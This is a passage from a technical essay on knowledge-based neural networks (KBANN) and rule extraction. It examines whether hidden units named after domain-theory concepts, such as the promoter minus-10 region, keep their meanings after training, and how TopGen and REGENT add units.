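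Sutton's paper predates KBANN and is about networks that learn one set of patterns and then another. Applying it here means treating the domain theory as the first set, which seems fair because backpropagation works the same way wherever the initial weights came from. The argument shows which way training pushes a unit but not how far the unit moves before the errors are gone, so units' meanings may still usually be stable.

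### Renaming the concepts changes no score

The usual scores will not reveal that a hidden concept's name has become wrong, because renaming the hidden concepts throughout any extracted rule set does not change its prediction on any possible input, as long as no two concepts share a name and none takes the name of an input or output.

Some hidden concepts depend only on inputs. The inputs keep their names and values, so each of these concepts is true under its new name exactly when it was true under its old one. Concepts one level up depend only on the inputs and these first concepts, so their truth values do not change either. Since no conclusion depends on itself, the same step can be repeated up to the outputs. It works for AND, OR, NOT and M-of-N because they all use only the truth values of their antecedents.

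Accuracy and fidelity depend on nothing but the rules' predictions, so both are the same under every naming.

The truth of the individual rules is another matter. Suppose extraction from the network for red squares gives these two rules:

- square :- four equal sides
- red square :- square, red

The rule for "square" is false because a rhombus also has four equal sides. Renaming the hidden concept "rhombus" makes its rule true, but the rule for the output then becomes "every red rhombus is a red square", which is false. Both versions classify every shape identically, so testing the final answer cannot favour either one.

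In a real case from *Constructive Induction*, the added units started from small random weights, so chance determined whether each one became active when a feature was present or when it was absent. As a result, the extracted rules were full of double negatives. Towell and colleagues cleaned up the rules by inverting every added unit with a negative bias. They reversed the signs of the unit's bias and of all its links, and adjusted the biases of the units it fed. With a logistic unit, this changes an activation of a to 1 − a and leaves the network's output unchanged. So even whether one of these units stood for a concept or its negation was chosen to make the rules easier to read.

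The proof covers all five measures of rule quality listed in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers. The measures are accuracy, fidelity, consistency (whether rules from different training runs make the same predictions), completeness (the share of examples that the rules cover) and comprehensibility, which researchers measure by the number and length of the rules. Renaming units affects none of them. The review also describes unit-by-unit extraction as taking the concept associated with each unit as the consequent of its rule, so the practice that needs checking is still part of the standard account.

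People who judge comprehensibility by reading the rules will probably find "Minus10" clearer than "unit 7", and Towell and Shavlik give this as their reason for keeping the labels. But a name can make a rule easier to read even when the name is wrong.

### What the fidelity figures show

Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the examples that they had used for training:

| Problem and algorithm | All examples | Network right | Network wrong |
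|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |

The last row as printed must contain an error, since 98% and 10% cannot average 99%. Even so, the M-of-N rules reproduce the network's answers much better than the SUBSET rules do, which is good evidence that a dozen or so readable rules can stand in for a network with thousands of links.

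The rules agree with the network much less often where the network is wrong. These cases are rare (the splice-junction figures imply that the network was right on about 97% of its training examples), so they barely affect the overall score. The promoter problem has only two possible answers, so rules that disagree with a mistaken network must be correct. Such disagreements help anyone who wants a classifier, and they fit Towell and Shavlik's view that extraction removes some of the network's overfitting. But they also make the rules less useful for finding out why the network makes mistakes, since the rules are least faithful to the network in those cases.

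None of this bears on the names. The figures for promoters would be the same if "Minus10" and "Minus35" changed places throughout the rules.

Towell and Shavlik also tested rule extraction on two artificial classification problems whose correct rules they knew. They damaged the correct domain theories in various ways, trained networks from the damaged versions and extracted rules. On the simpler problem, the M-of-N algorithm recovered the original rules under four of five kinds of damage, and under the fifth it added a few useless antecedents. This is stronger evidence than fidelity because it compares the extracted rules with the correct ones. But the rules in these problems go directly from features such as jacket colour to the answer, with no named concept in between, so the test could not detect a wrong name.

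Fidelity also has a more familiar weakness, which is that a description can be faithful to a network and still leave out what made the network good. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's output but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the costs. Extracted promoter rules do not have this problem, since they are about as accurate as their network. But they show that a rule set can score well on both fidelity and accuracy without settling whether its names still describe the network's units.

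Recent work mostly still relies on these scores and sometimes conflates them. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026), which extracts logic programs from deep networks, reports rules that are 94% accurate from a network that is 96.3% accurate, and takes the rules' high accuracy to demonstrate their fidelity. With those accuracies, the rules and the network could agree on anywhere from about 90% to 98% of cases. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers often use "fidelity" and "completeness" for agreement with the training data instead of the network. It proposes the stricter question of whether a rule set allows more than one function from inputs to outputs. Even if a rule set allows only one, its hidden concepts could have the wrong names, because renaming them does not change the function.

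Exact extraction also depends on units keeping their names. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) criticises KBANN and similar methods for approximating a network after training, which leaves a permanent gap in fidelity. It proposes networks that can be read directly as logical formulas. If a hidden unit in such a network took its name from a domain theory and its meaning then shifted, the formula would still be exact, but the unit's name would be wrong.

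### Rules that leave out the hidden units

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1994), Thrun objected to turning each unit into a rule. This works only if links are sparse and activations are close to 0 or 1, and researchers had to use special training, starting weights or architectures to get networks like that. In ordinary networks the internal representation is usually distributed, and single hidden units "typically do not represent clear, logical entities". Thrun argues that limiting rule extraction to specially built networks would exclude most existing networks and discourage the distributed representations that many researchers credit for networks' success on new cases.

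Towell and Shavlik had already conceded part of this in 1991, when they wrote that their method applied only to knowledge-based networks because randomly configured ones violate its assumptions. But a knowledge-based network may also stop satisfying those assumptions after training. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini et al., 2024) defines a local representation as one in which each number has a well-delimited meaning, whereas in a distributed representation a single number means almost nothing without its neighbours. KBANN starts with a local representation in its named units, but ordinary backpropagation has no term that rewards keeping it. Thrun's objection therefore becomes stronger as training moves a network away from its starting rules.

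Thrun's alternative was to extract rules that mention only inputs and outputs. To prove a rule such as "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the answer is yes", the method assumes that the inputs lie in those ranges but the answer is no. It gives each unit a range of possible activations, then narrows these ranges by working forwards and backwards through the network with linear programming, which finds the largest and smallest values that a set of linear constraints allows. If the constraints contradict each other, no input can break the rule, so the rule is proved for that network.

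Thrun tried this on a network that had learned the geometry of a five-joint robot arm mounted on a table. The rules had to state which joint angles were safe and which would drive the arm into the table. One rule covered 17.1% of all possible positions with only two conditions, an angle of at most 90.5° at the second joint and at most 27.3° at the third. But the rules became very specific near the table's surface. The first ten covered about 30% of the positions on average, and 10,000 covered only 84%. The method is also slow, and it can fail to confirm a correct rule because it analyses each layer of weights separately. Thrun doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for every network.

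*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik (1995), goes further in ignoring the inside of the network. Their program, TREPAN, queries the network and builds a decision tree that approximates its outputs. Methods of this kind also scale better. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) notes that methods based on a network's internal connections typically work only for very small networks, because the search grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

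Rules from inputs to outputs avoid the naming problem because the data fixes the meaning of every term in them. In the example of the red squares, the rule would be "red square :- four equal sides, red". One labelled red rhombus is enough to prove this rule false. In the two-rule version, the same rhombus proves only that at least one of the rules is false, not which one.

The original promoter theory has 14 rules. Written without its intermediate concepts ("contact", "conformation" and the two regions), it becomes 64, one for each combination of four minus-35 patterns, four minus-10 patterns and four conformation patterns. Losing those concepts is a bigger problem than the added length, because the purpose of refinement was to return a corrected domain theory to the people who had supplied it. A biologist who wanted to know whether the published minus-10 patterns were too strict would find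 no separate rule for the minus-10 region.

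## What the first rule-based networks showed after training

The rules extracted from the promoter network still define the minus-10 and minus-35 regions separately, so each definition can be compared with the one used to build the network. The protein RNA polymerase binds to the DNA at these two regions to start copying a gene.

Towell and Shavlik took the 53 promoters from a published compilation and cut the 53 other sequences at random from a 1,500-letter fragment of viral DNA. They believed the fragment contained no promoters because RNA polymerase does not bind to it. Of the 57 positions in each example, 50 come before the point where copying starts. The starting rules classify every example as a non-promoter, so they are right on half.

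The rules nevertheless gave training a good start. Towell and Shavlik report an error rate of 7.5% on new sequences after training on 80 examples. About 15 examples were enough to bring the network within five percentage points of that, while an ordinary network needed more than 50 to get similarly close to its own best. The rules seem to have been valuable for what training could turn them into, since their concepts were much less useful in their original form. LINUS, another system of the time, gave a decision-tree learner the truth value of every conclusion in the original rules as an extra input. The learner did slightly worse with these inputs than without them, though the difference was not statistically significant.

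### The minus-10 rules, position by position

The table below compares the four original patterns for the minus-10 region with the extracted rules. N stands for any letter, and the points are the weights in the extracted rules. Old and new rules are paired by the positions they use. The last two columns give the share of random sequences that would match if all four letters were equally likely and independent.

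| Original pattern | Extracted rule | Matches before | Matches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANANT from −13 | More than 10 points: 3.8 for each original letter, 3.0 for G at −13 or C at −10, minus 3.0 for A at −13 or T at −10 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 10 |
| TANNNT from −12 | Two of C at −12, A at −11 and T at −7, but no A or G at −12, nothing except A at −11, and no C or G at −7 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 21 |
| TATAAT from −13 | More than 10 points: 3.0 for each of T, A and T at −13 to −11 and T at −8, 1.8 for G at −10 or A at −9 | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 41 |
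| TATAAT from −14 | More than 10 points: 3.5 for each match with T, A, A or T, A, A, C or T; minus 1.7 or 2.2 for most other letters | 1 in 4,096 | 1 in 12 |

The last row assumes a threshold of 10, as in the other weighted rules. With a threshold of 1, any three matching letters would be enough, and the rule would hold for nearly half of all random sequences.

None of the extracted rules in the table mentions a position that its original rule did not use. KBANN had linked each pattern's unit to all 57 positions, so training could have made the unit detect something elsewhere in the sequence, such as a quirk of the viral DNA. The absence of new positions is the best evidence in the published rules that "Minus10" still refers to the minus-10 region. But the result is tidier than one would expect from free training, since new letters at the original positions gained or lost as much as 3 points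 while no letter anywhere else gained enough to appear in the extracted rules. The articles do not comment on this. Extraction removes links with small weights, so a weak influence spread across other positions would not show.

Most of the changes look like a better definition of the same thing, because the rules no longer require a perfect match. In the last row, any five matching letters out of six now suffice, and four suffice in about 80% of cases. That row also accepts either T or A at its third position and either T or C at its sixth. Towell and Shavlik point out that such rules resemble the weight matrices biologists already used, which score each letter at each position and add up the scores.

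Other changes are harder to read as improvements. In the first row, a G at −13 scores 3.0 points and the T that the biologists specified scores 3.8, so the rule hardly distinguishes them. The first and third rows also conflict. Both describe a region that starts at −13, and both originally required an A at −10. After training, the first rule gives A 3.8 points at that position, C 3.0 and G none, while the third gives G 1.8 points and A none. They can't both be right about the fourth letter of a minus-10 region. Each unit may catch promoters that the other misses, or the weights may reflect accidents in 53 promoters. Such accidents are to be expected with about 3,000 links and 106 examples.

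The second rule has a C at −12 where the original has a T, which may be a misprint. Taken literally, the rule accepts C at −12 together with A at −7, but rejects the same sequence with the standard T at −12. Towell and Shavlik had printed the same rule in 1991 with an extra blank at the start of each pattern, which moves every letter one place to the right. There they describe a T in "position 11" that must not be replaced by G or A, and with the extra blank, position 11 is where the table has its C. If the letter should be T, the rule accepts the original pattern and two near misses, and is a clear example of refinement. If C is correct, training has tuned the unit to a letter that the biologists never listed.

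Whatever the letter, the four extracted rules together accept roughly 10% to 25% of random sequences, compared with about 2% for the original rules. This is no problem for the network, because a promoter also needs a minus-35 region and there were only 53 non-promoters to reject. But someone using the rules to scan a long stretch of DNA for minus-10 regions would get many false alarms. The extracted definition no longer misses most real regions, as the original did, but it is probably worse at rejecting other sequences.

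### The minus-35 rules

One extracted minus-35 rule, TTGNCA from −36, is identical to one of the originals. The others changed. CTTGAC from −37 lost its first T and now requires any three of the remaining letters, C, T, G, A and C. A random sequence has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching the original rule and about a 1 in 10 chance of matching the new one. Another rule gives most of its weight to T at −36, G at −34 and A at −31, and any two of these reach the threshold unless a penalised letter is present.

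The rule that seems to descend from TTGAC contains a letter swap like the doubtful one in the minus-10 region. At −32 it now gives T 4 points and C, the original letter, only 1.5. Here nothing in the text suggests a misprint. The rule still recognises many sequences with the original letters, because three 4-point matches are enough, but nobody checked its ranking of T above C in the minus-35 region against separate data.

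The unit for the region as a whole may have changed too. Originally, any one of its four patterns was enough to switch it on. Towell and Shavlik also ran SUBSET, their baseline algorithm, on the same network, and its rules require two out of three of these patterns to hold together, with a further set of letter combinations as an alternative. The M-of-N rules list the patterns as plain alternatives. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and neither is fully reliable. Towell and Shavlik cut the printed SUBSET rules down so far that the rules got about a quarter of the examples wrong, while the M-of-N algorithm retrains the biases before it writes any rules, so it describes a slightly different network.

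A reader can judge the rules in this way, but not the units themselves, because the articles report only their authors' inspection of trained networks and no measurement of the units. The abstract of Towell's thesis mentions tests of accuracy, robustness to wrong rules and how much extraction simplifies a network, but no test of what units mean, though an abstract could easily omit one.

### The disappearance of "conformation"

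The trained network and EITHER both dropped "conformation", the condition about the twist of the DNA, and LINUS seldom used it. The four conformation rules are meant to ensure that the twist lines up the two binding sites.

Towell and Shavlik wrote in 1991 that the deletion reflects "an underlying property of the data". By 1993 they offered it as an example of machine learning providing evidence about a biological theory. The earlier wording is safer because all three systems learned from the same 106 sequences. Their agreement shows that the result is not peculiar to neural networks, but it can't show that other promoters would give the same result.

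The way the rules were written is a further reason for caution. The shortest conformation rule requires three letters, AANNA from −45. Two others require eight exact letters each, scattered over more than 40 positions, and the last requires 17. A random sequence would match all 17 about once in 17 billion times. Under the translation Towell and Shavlik describe, the unit for that rule starts with a bias of 66. A typical sequence matches four or five of the letters and supplies a net input of about 17, so the unit's activation is around 10⁻²¹. Since a hidden unit's error signal shrinks with its activation, backpropagation could hardly have altered this unit, let alone loosened its pattern as it loosened TATAAT. The activation for the two eight-letter rules is typically below one in a billion, so only the AANNA rule had a realistic chance of being refined.

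The symbolic systems dropped this strict condition for different reasons. EITHER looks for minimal corrections, and deleting a requirement that almost no promoter meets is a small change that allows it to accept promoters. LINUS could use conformation only as a predefined true-or-false input, and an input that is false for nearly every sequence cannot help to separate them. All three systems would probably have discarded these rules even if the twist of the helix mattered a good deal.

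Another possibility is that conformation is unnecessary for classifying these data. The patterns for the two regions are tied to fixed positions, with only a few alternative starting points, so they already include some of the alignment that conformation was supposed to guarantee. And if the two regions are enough to tell these promoters from one piece of viral DNA, training would not favor keeping a third condition, even a real one.

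These results show little about what the conformation unit itself came to represent. The output unit could have stopped depending on it just by lowering its own bias from 6 to below 4, so that contact alone was enough. The conformation unit would then have kept its original definition and even its original link. The M-of-N algorithm would still have deleted that link if it made no difference on any training example. SUBSET does not use the examples, and it also left conformation out, which suggests that the link had in fact weakened, although SUBSET's printed rules were heavily cut. The unit clearly lost its role, but the evidence that its concept is biologically unimportant is weak. The simplest explanation is that the literal rules were too strict to be useful on this data set.

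### Repairing rules that were damaged on purpose

Towell and Shavlik had a correct theory to compare the extracted rules with for each of their two artificial problems, but nobody had one for promoters. The two problems come from the MONKS problems, a benchmark of 432 invented figures described by six features, including head shape, body shape and jacket colour. In the first problem, a figure is a monk if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In the second, a figure is a monk if exactly two of six listed conditions hold.

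The researchers made five faulty versions of the first theory and fifteen of the second by deleting conditions, adding unnecessary ones, replacing correct ones with wrong ones, reversing some, or changing the number required. They trained each network on a small share of the figures, extracted rules, and enlarged the training set until the network and both sets of extracted rules classified all 432 figures correctly or there were no more figures to add. They repeated this 25 times for each version they plotted.

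The M-of-N algorithm recovered the original rules for four of the five faulty versions of the first theory, and it found the correct rules for the second problem whenever it learned that problem at all. The second result is more interesting for the question of meaning, because one threshold unit cannot switch on when two conditions are met and off again when three are. The network needs something like a unit for "at least two" and another for "at least three". These intermediate concepts had no names that could turn out wrong, but the return of the correct rules after training is some evidence that hidden units can keep or regain their intended functions.

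In all but one case, the extracted M-of-N rules classified every figure correctly after fewer training examples than the original network needed. At that stage, the networks classified all their training examples correctly but misclassified other figures because many small weights carried chance correlations. Extraction removed those links. This helps if the aim is a correct theory, but it makes the rules less reliable as evidence about the units, because a unit may still respond to inputs that its rule leaves out.

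With seven of the fifteen faulty versions of the second theory, the network could not learn even its training examples. This happened, for instance, when the starting rule had one required condition swapped for an unnecessary one, or required exactly four conditions instead of two. An ordinary network with random starting weights could learn the problem reliably from 47% of the figures. The knowledge-based network got stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights from which every small change increases the error. Towell and Shavlik had hoped that a network given bad rules would fall back on learning from scratch.

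These failures complicate the idea that units should stay stable. In the promoter network, a unit may drift away from a good concept. Here the starting concepts were wrong, and training did not move the network far enough away from them. None of the damage was severe by the paper's estimate, so small errors in a theory can apparently have quite different effects depending on the problem.

The promoter theory tolerated much more. Towell and Shavlik damaged its rules at random and compared the resulting networks with ordinary ones on new sequences. Adding unnecessary conditions did little harm. Even with one added for every two original conditions, the knowledge-based networks remained more accurate. Reversing conditions, so that a required letter became forbidden, did the most harm, but the knowledge-based networks stayed more accurate until roughly 30% of the conditions were reversed.

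A network can start from a badly wrong definition of the minus-10 region and still predict promoters better than an ordinary network. This is good news for users with imperfect theories, but it also makes accuracy weaker evidence of what the units mean. Training may have repaired the definition or worked around it using other units, and the accuracy figures are compatible with both.

### Wiring without the starting concepts

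If the named units drifted so far that their original definitions no longer mattered, the starting weights might be dispensable, and a knowledge-based network's advantage would come from the number of its units and how they connect. Towell and Shavlik tested this by copying each promoter network and replacing all the weights and biases that came from the rules with random values within 0.5 of zero. Each copy had the same layers and links, including a unit in the place of "minus-10", but that unit's starting weights did not make it a detector of minus-10 regions.

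Over 110 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data in turn serves as the test set, the structure-only networks trained more slowly than the full ones and made significantly more errors on new sequences. The wiring alone gave no measurable benefit over ordinary networks with a single hidden layer, which did slightly better, although that difference could have been chance.

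Towell and Shavlik also tested whether the rules help only by identifying the relevant letters. They built ordinary networks whose hidden units had links only from the positions and letters that the rules mention, then restored the missing links in steps of 5%. With no links restored, these networks did worse than fully connected ones. The best network, with 15% of the missing links restored, did better than the fully connected network but significantly worse than KBANN. Towell and Shavlik concluded that KBANN's advantage comes from the combination of weights that pick out relevant letters and a structure that assembles them into useful intermediate concepts.

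Networks that began with the rules' definitions did much better than networks with the same wiring and no definitions. This is indirect evidence against wholesale drift, because the difference would be hard to explain if training quickly erased the definitions. However, a unit that begins as a detector of TATAAT may guide the rest of the network towards a good solution early in training and then come to detect something else. The test compared only accuracy and training time, so ruling this out would require examining the units at the end of training.

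In 1989, B. F. Katz described another early network in a paper on combining learning from explanations with learning from examples. According to Towell and Shavlik, it also started from a knowledge base, but the aim was to classify objects faster, not more accurately. Its design let it add connections during learning, and these bypassed the intermediate stages of reasoning. The network's resemblance to the knowledge base was "rapidly lost during learning", and its corrections could no longer be turned back into rules.

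In Katz's network, an intermediate concept could become irrelevant without changing its definition, because the input could affect the answer without passing through it. KBANN makes this harder by adding links only between neighbouring levels, so information about a DNA letter has to pass through the hidden units to reach the promoter unit. This keeps the hidden units in use, but the same units must also represent whatever the network needs to learn about promoters, including things its theory has no term for.

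## How missing concepts force existing units to change

Large shifts in meaning often begin when the domain theory has no term for an intermediate concept that the correct rules require. Towell and Shavlik explain that a network lacking the terms it needs "will modify existing terms" to compensate. Opitz and Shavlik (1993), in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, warn that training can then corrupt the original rules, even correct ones.

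### One concept too few

Suppose a network has to learn who may enter a building. Employees need a card (p) and a code (q). Visitors need an invitation (r) and an escort (s). The correct condition is therefore Y if (p and q) or (r and s), but the domain theory covers only employees:

- Y :- B
- B :- p, q

B is the unit named "employee". Its rule is correct, but the theory has no term for visitors.

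KBANN sets the weights from p and q to B at 4 each and B's bias at 6. It sets the weight from B to Y at 4 and Y's bias at 2. It also links r and s to B with weights near zero. Because KBANN adds links only between neighbouring levels, r and s can affect Y only through B.

For an ordinary visitor, r and s are true and p and q are false. B's net input is 6 below its bias, which gives B an activation of 0.0025 and Y an activation of 0.12. Y should be at 1, so its error signal is 0.88. The signal at B is this number times the weight between the two units, times B's own factor a(1 − a):

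0.88 × 4 × 0.0025 × 0.9975 ≈ 0.009

The result is small but positive, so training raises the weights from r and s and lowers B's bias. Each visitor makes the employee unit slightly more responsive to visitors.

When the visitor also has a card, B's activation is 0.12 and its error signal is 0.34, about forty times as large as without the card. Someone with only a card and an invitation should stay out. Such cases push the weights back down, but their error signal at B is initially only about −0.075.

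No amount of training can make B right in every case. Let B have any weights and any bias θ. To come on for an ordinary employee and an ordinary visitor, it needs

w(p) + w(q) > θ and w(r) + w(s) > θ

To stay off for someone with only a card and an invitation, and for someone with only a code and an escort, it needs

w(p) + w(r) ≤ θ and w(q) + w(s) ≤ θ

Adding the two inequalities in the upper line shows that the four weights sum to more than 2θ, but adding those in the lower line shows that they sum to at most 2θ. This is a contradiction, so no single threshold unit can compute the full condition. Y can't fix this, because its only input is B's activation. It can only turn on when B's net input is above some level, or below it, so the two units together can compute no more than one threshold unit can.

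By the same argument, a compromise unit that comes on for both ordinary employees and ordinary visitors must give the wrong output for at least two of the four mixed pairs, which combine one employee item with one visitor item.

One such compromise has a weight of 4 on all four links and a bias of 6, so B encodes the rule "2 of {p, q, r, s}". The table compares this compromise with the original theory and with a network that has a second hidden unit, C, for "r and s".

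| True conditions | Number of cases | May enter? | Original theory | B as "2 of {p, q, r, s}" | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none or one | 5 | no | no | no | no |
| p and q only | 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| r and s only | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| one of p, q and one of r, s | 4 | no | no | yes | no |
| r, s and one of p, q | 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| p, q and one or both of r, s | 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

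The rule B ends up computing depends on the training data. If the data contains no mixed pairs, "2 of {p, q, r, s}" makes no errors, so training doesn't move B away from it. An extraction algorithm then defines an employee as anyone with two of a card, a code, an invitation and an escort. This rule is short and readable, but it describes neither employees nor the people who may enter.

If all sixteen cases are equally common, the two-of-four rule gets twelve right, one fewer than the original theory. Training would favour a different compromise, such as weights of 4 from p and q, weights of 2 from r and s, and a bias of 7. This gets fifteen right and fails only for the ordinary visitor. But it also turns "employee" on for someone who has a card, an invitation and an escort but doesn't know the code, so B has shifted here too.

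More data doesn't help, as Opitz and Shavlik show in *Connectionist Theory Refinement*. They built a KBANN network from a small theory that had only two of the three correct rules for a concept b. Even after training on every possible example, the network couldn't fully learn the task.

### A second unit makes the right answer possible

With C in place, B can keep its original weights. C has weights of 4 from r and s and a bias of 6, and Y comes on if either B or C does. An ordinary visitor now gives Y an activation of 0.82, and a mixed pair gives it 0.26.

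This arrangement does not force B to keep its meaning, though. Suppose B has already drifted to the compromise with fifteen correct answers when C is added. C then corrects the one remaining error, so the network is right in all sixteen cases. B still turns on for the person with a card, an invitation and an escort. That person may enter, so there is no error to train B to switch off. B is therefore still named "employee" but represents the wrong condition.

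Including C from the start reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. As Sutton argued, backpropagation mostly changes units that already matter to the answer. At first, B matters far more than C, so B may take on part of the new work before C has learned much.

Sutton thought learning should work by "generate and test". Units with no effect on the answer could try out new features without harm. Once a feature proved useful, the procedure would keep it and protect it from further change. If a feature later became useless, training could weaken its outgoing link and leave its incoming weights alone, so that the feature could return quickly when needed. In a knowledge-based network, this would leave some units unused but still accurately named.

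The paper sketches some ways to move in this direction but doesn't offer a finished method. One is to give each weight its own step size, adjusted so that all weights change by the same amount. This would limit changes to heavily used units like B and make better use of idle ones like C.

### Deleting rules from the promoter theory

If missing concepts are a special problem for these networks, deleting rules should greatly reduce their accuracy. Towell and Shavlik tested this on the promoter theory by deleting rules at random, sparing only the top-level rule for promoters. The knowledge-based networks remained more accurate than ordinary networks until about 10% of the rules were deleted, whereas they had kept that advantage with roughly 30% of the individual conditions reversed.

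These percentages are not directly comparable, because one rule contains several conditions. With thirteen rules open to deletion, 10% is only one or two rules, and their importance varies. Deleting one minus-10 pattern leaves three others, but deleting the rule for "contact" removes the theory's only connection between the binding regions and promoters, so KBANN has to connect the detached parts with low-weight links.

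Still, the difference makes sense given how KBANN builds a network. Training can change the sign of an existing link or strengthen one that starts near zero. But deleting a rule usually removes its unit, and training can't create a new one.

Adding random rules had little effect on accuracy. Towell and Shavlik conclude that "it is better to say too much than too little", but this test gives that only modest support. The added rules had four random conditions on average, so a typical one would match about 1 in 256 sequences, and many probably never matched any example. The test that added unnecessary conditions to existing rules is more convincing evidence. Both tests, like the other damage tests, measured accuracy, not what the remaining units came to represent.

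DAID, a later extension of KBANN, helps when an expert has left a condition out of a rule, and it does so without adding units. As Opitz and Shavlik describe it, DAID traces errors back to the lowest level of the theory, looks for input features that correlate with those errors, and strengthens the links from those features. In the building example, however, the lowest level contains only B, so DAID would strengthen B's links from r and s and probably speed up the shift.

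### Five extra units for splice junctions

Earlier experiments had shown that the theory for splice junctions, the second DNA problem, lacked some intermediate concepts. To compensate, Towell and colleagues added five hidden units to the network. They based the design on "recognition cones" from computer vision, each of which scans a small area of an image. Because many signals in DNA are also local, each unit took input from only a 20-letter window, slightly longer than several features in the theory. Neighbouring windows overlapped by half. Shorter windows and different overlaps made no significant difference.

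Linking each extra unit to just one output kept the rules simpler, because no unit had to encode a feature for both kinds of boundary. The links also bypassed the theory's intermediate concepts, so the new units could contribute evidence directly to the answer.

The extra units improved the accuracy of both the network and the extracted rules. The rules were also fairly stable. Towell and colleagues trained ten networks on different selections of the data and printed four rules, containing twenty conditions in all, from one of them. They counted fourteen conditions that also appeared in at least six of the other nine networks. Some agreement was expected because any two training sets shared 89% of their examples, but the units started from random weights and could have learned different features each time.

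Even when a unit's rule was stable, its label, made from its window and output, was a placeholder until somebody could work out the unit's biological significance. The unit "I/E[1..20]", for example, reads positions 1 to 20 and feeds the output for intron/exon boundaries, where a stretch that the cell removes ends. Its rule includes G, T, A and G at positions 1, 2, 3 and 5. In the original theory, these letters belong to the pattern for the opposite boundary, exon/intron, where such a stretch begins. The rule for the other printed unit that feeds the intron/exon output includes the same four letters.

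One plausible explanation is that both units detect the opposite boundary and help the output rule it out, which the original intron/exon rule has no condition for. The printed rules omit their weights, so they can't confirm this, and Towell and colleagues say only that the new rules seem to identify biologically significant structures. But if the explanation is right, anyone who took "I/E[1..20]" for the name of a concept would think the unit did the opposite of what it does.

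The experiment also did not test whether the extra units kept the old ones from changing. That would have required comparing the theory's named units in networks with and without the additions, but the paper compares only error rates and extracted rules.

### TopGen and REGENT

Towell and colleagues chose the positions of their extra units by hand. TopGen, which Opitz and Shavlik introduced in 1993, searches for useful positions automatically. It first trains the KBANN network, then uses the training examples to estimate how often each unit is wrongly off and how often it is wrongly on.

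TopGen's next step depends on the error and the kind of unit. If B, a conjunction, is off too often, TopGen creates a new unit with links from all the inputs and places an OR unit above both B and the new unit. The OR unit takes over B's outgoing link to Y. The new unit can now learn "r and s", and B can stay as it was. If a conjunction is on too often, TopGen adds a new unit below it as an extra condition.

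TopGen trains each expanded network, scores it on examples held back from training, and then expands the best one. It did better than a similar method that added units to one side of the original network, which suggests that the position of a new unit matters. But it usually stopped finding improvements after 10 to 30 networks, because every candidate contained the whole original network.

Opitz and Shavlik therefore developed REGENT, which uses a genetic algorithm to search more widely. It keeps a population of 20 networks, all starting as variations on the KBANN network. It creates new candidates by adding units, as TopGen does, or by crossover, which divides the hidden units of two trained networks into groups and combines a group from each. Crossover tends to keep strongly linked units together to avoid breaking up rules.

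Opitz and Shavlik compared the systems on three DNA problems. The first two were finding promoters and splice junctions, with larger data sets than in most of the earlier work. The third was finding ribosome-binding sites, where a cell starts to translate a gene's message into protein. TopGen and REGENT each considered 500 networks.

| Problem | Hidden units in KBANN | Hidden units in TopGen | Hidden units in REGENT | REGENT's error on new sequences | Reduction from KBANN's error | Reduction from TopGen's error |
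|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome-binding sites | 18 | 42 | 70 | 8.2% | 12% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | 21 | 28 | 32 | 4.1% | 22% | 17% |
| Promoters | 31 | 40 | 75 | 4.2% | 33% | 21% |

REGENT's improvements over both systems were statistically significant on all three problems. TopGen alone apparently reduced KBANN's error by roughly 2%, 6% and 15%, so most of the gain seems to have come from the wider search. The original theory still helped, because starting REGENT from random networks raised its error to 9.7%, 6.3% and 5.1%.

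This is good evidence that the original networks had too few units, or the wrong arrangement of them, for the task, but much weaker evidence about what the units represent. Neither system scores a network on whether its named units still match their concepts. REGENT also passes trained weights to new networks, so a unit that has drifted in one network starts with the drifted definition in the next.

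Crossover adds a further difficulty because both parent networks may contain a unit that began as the minus-10 region, each trained separately. Depending on how the hidden units are divided, a new network can inherit both versions or neither. If it inherits both, the name applies equally to two units with different conditions. Opitz and Shavlik found that large parts of REGENT's networks were unused or duplicated the function of other units, but they don't say whether any duplicates had the same original name.

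### Finding names for the new units

Adding a unit can reduce the need for an existing one to change, but the new unit has no name. Towell and Shavlik recognised in 1993 that this brings back the problems of extracting rules from ordinary networks. Somebody has to find a name using only the unit's learned conditions, rather than check whether an existing name still fits.

In the building example, an expert who saw "r and s" would probably recognise an escorted visitor. But if every invited person in the training data also had an escort, the new unit might activate for the invitation alone. The expert could then name it "invited person" or assume that the rule had missed a condition, but couldn't tell from the data which concept the theory lacked.

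The names of the old units can also become uncertain. After TopGen's change, B still detects a card and a code, but the new OR unit has taken B's place in the rule for Y. Under KBANN's convention for alternative rules, the name "employee" would move up to the OR unit and include visitors. If the name stays with B, the OR unit needs a new one, such as "authorised person". The network gives the same answers under either naming, so only someone who knows what "employee" was supposed to mean can choose between them.

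### When the language of the theory doesn't fit

A theory can have all the right concepts and still lack a practical way to state the correct rules. Donoho and Rendell (1995) point out in *Rerepresenting and Restructuring Domain Theories* that the language that suits a rough first theory may not suit the corrected one. An expert can easily write a rule that six letters must all match. But if any four of the six are enough, ordinary if-then rules need fifteen versions, one for each choice of four letters.

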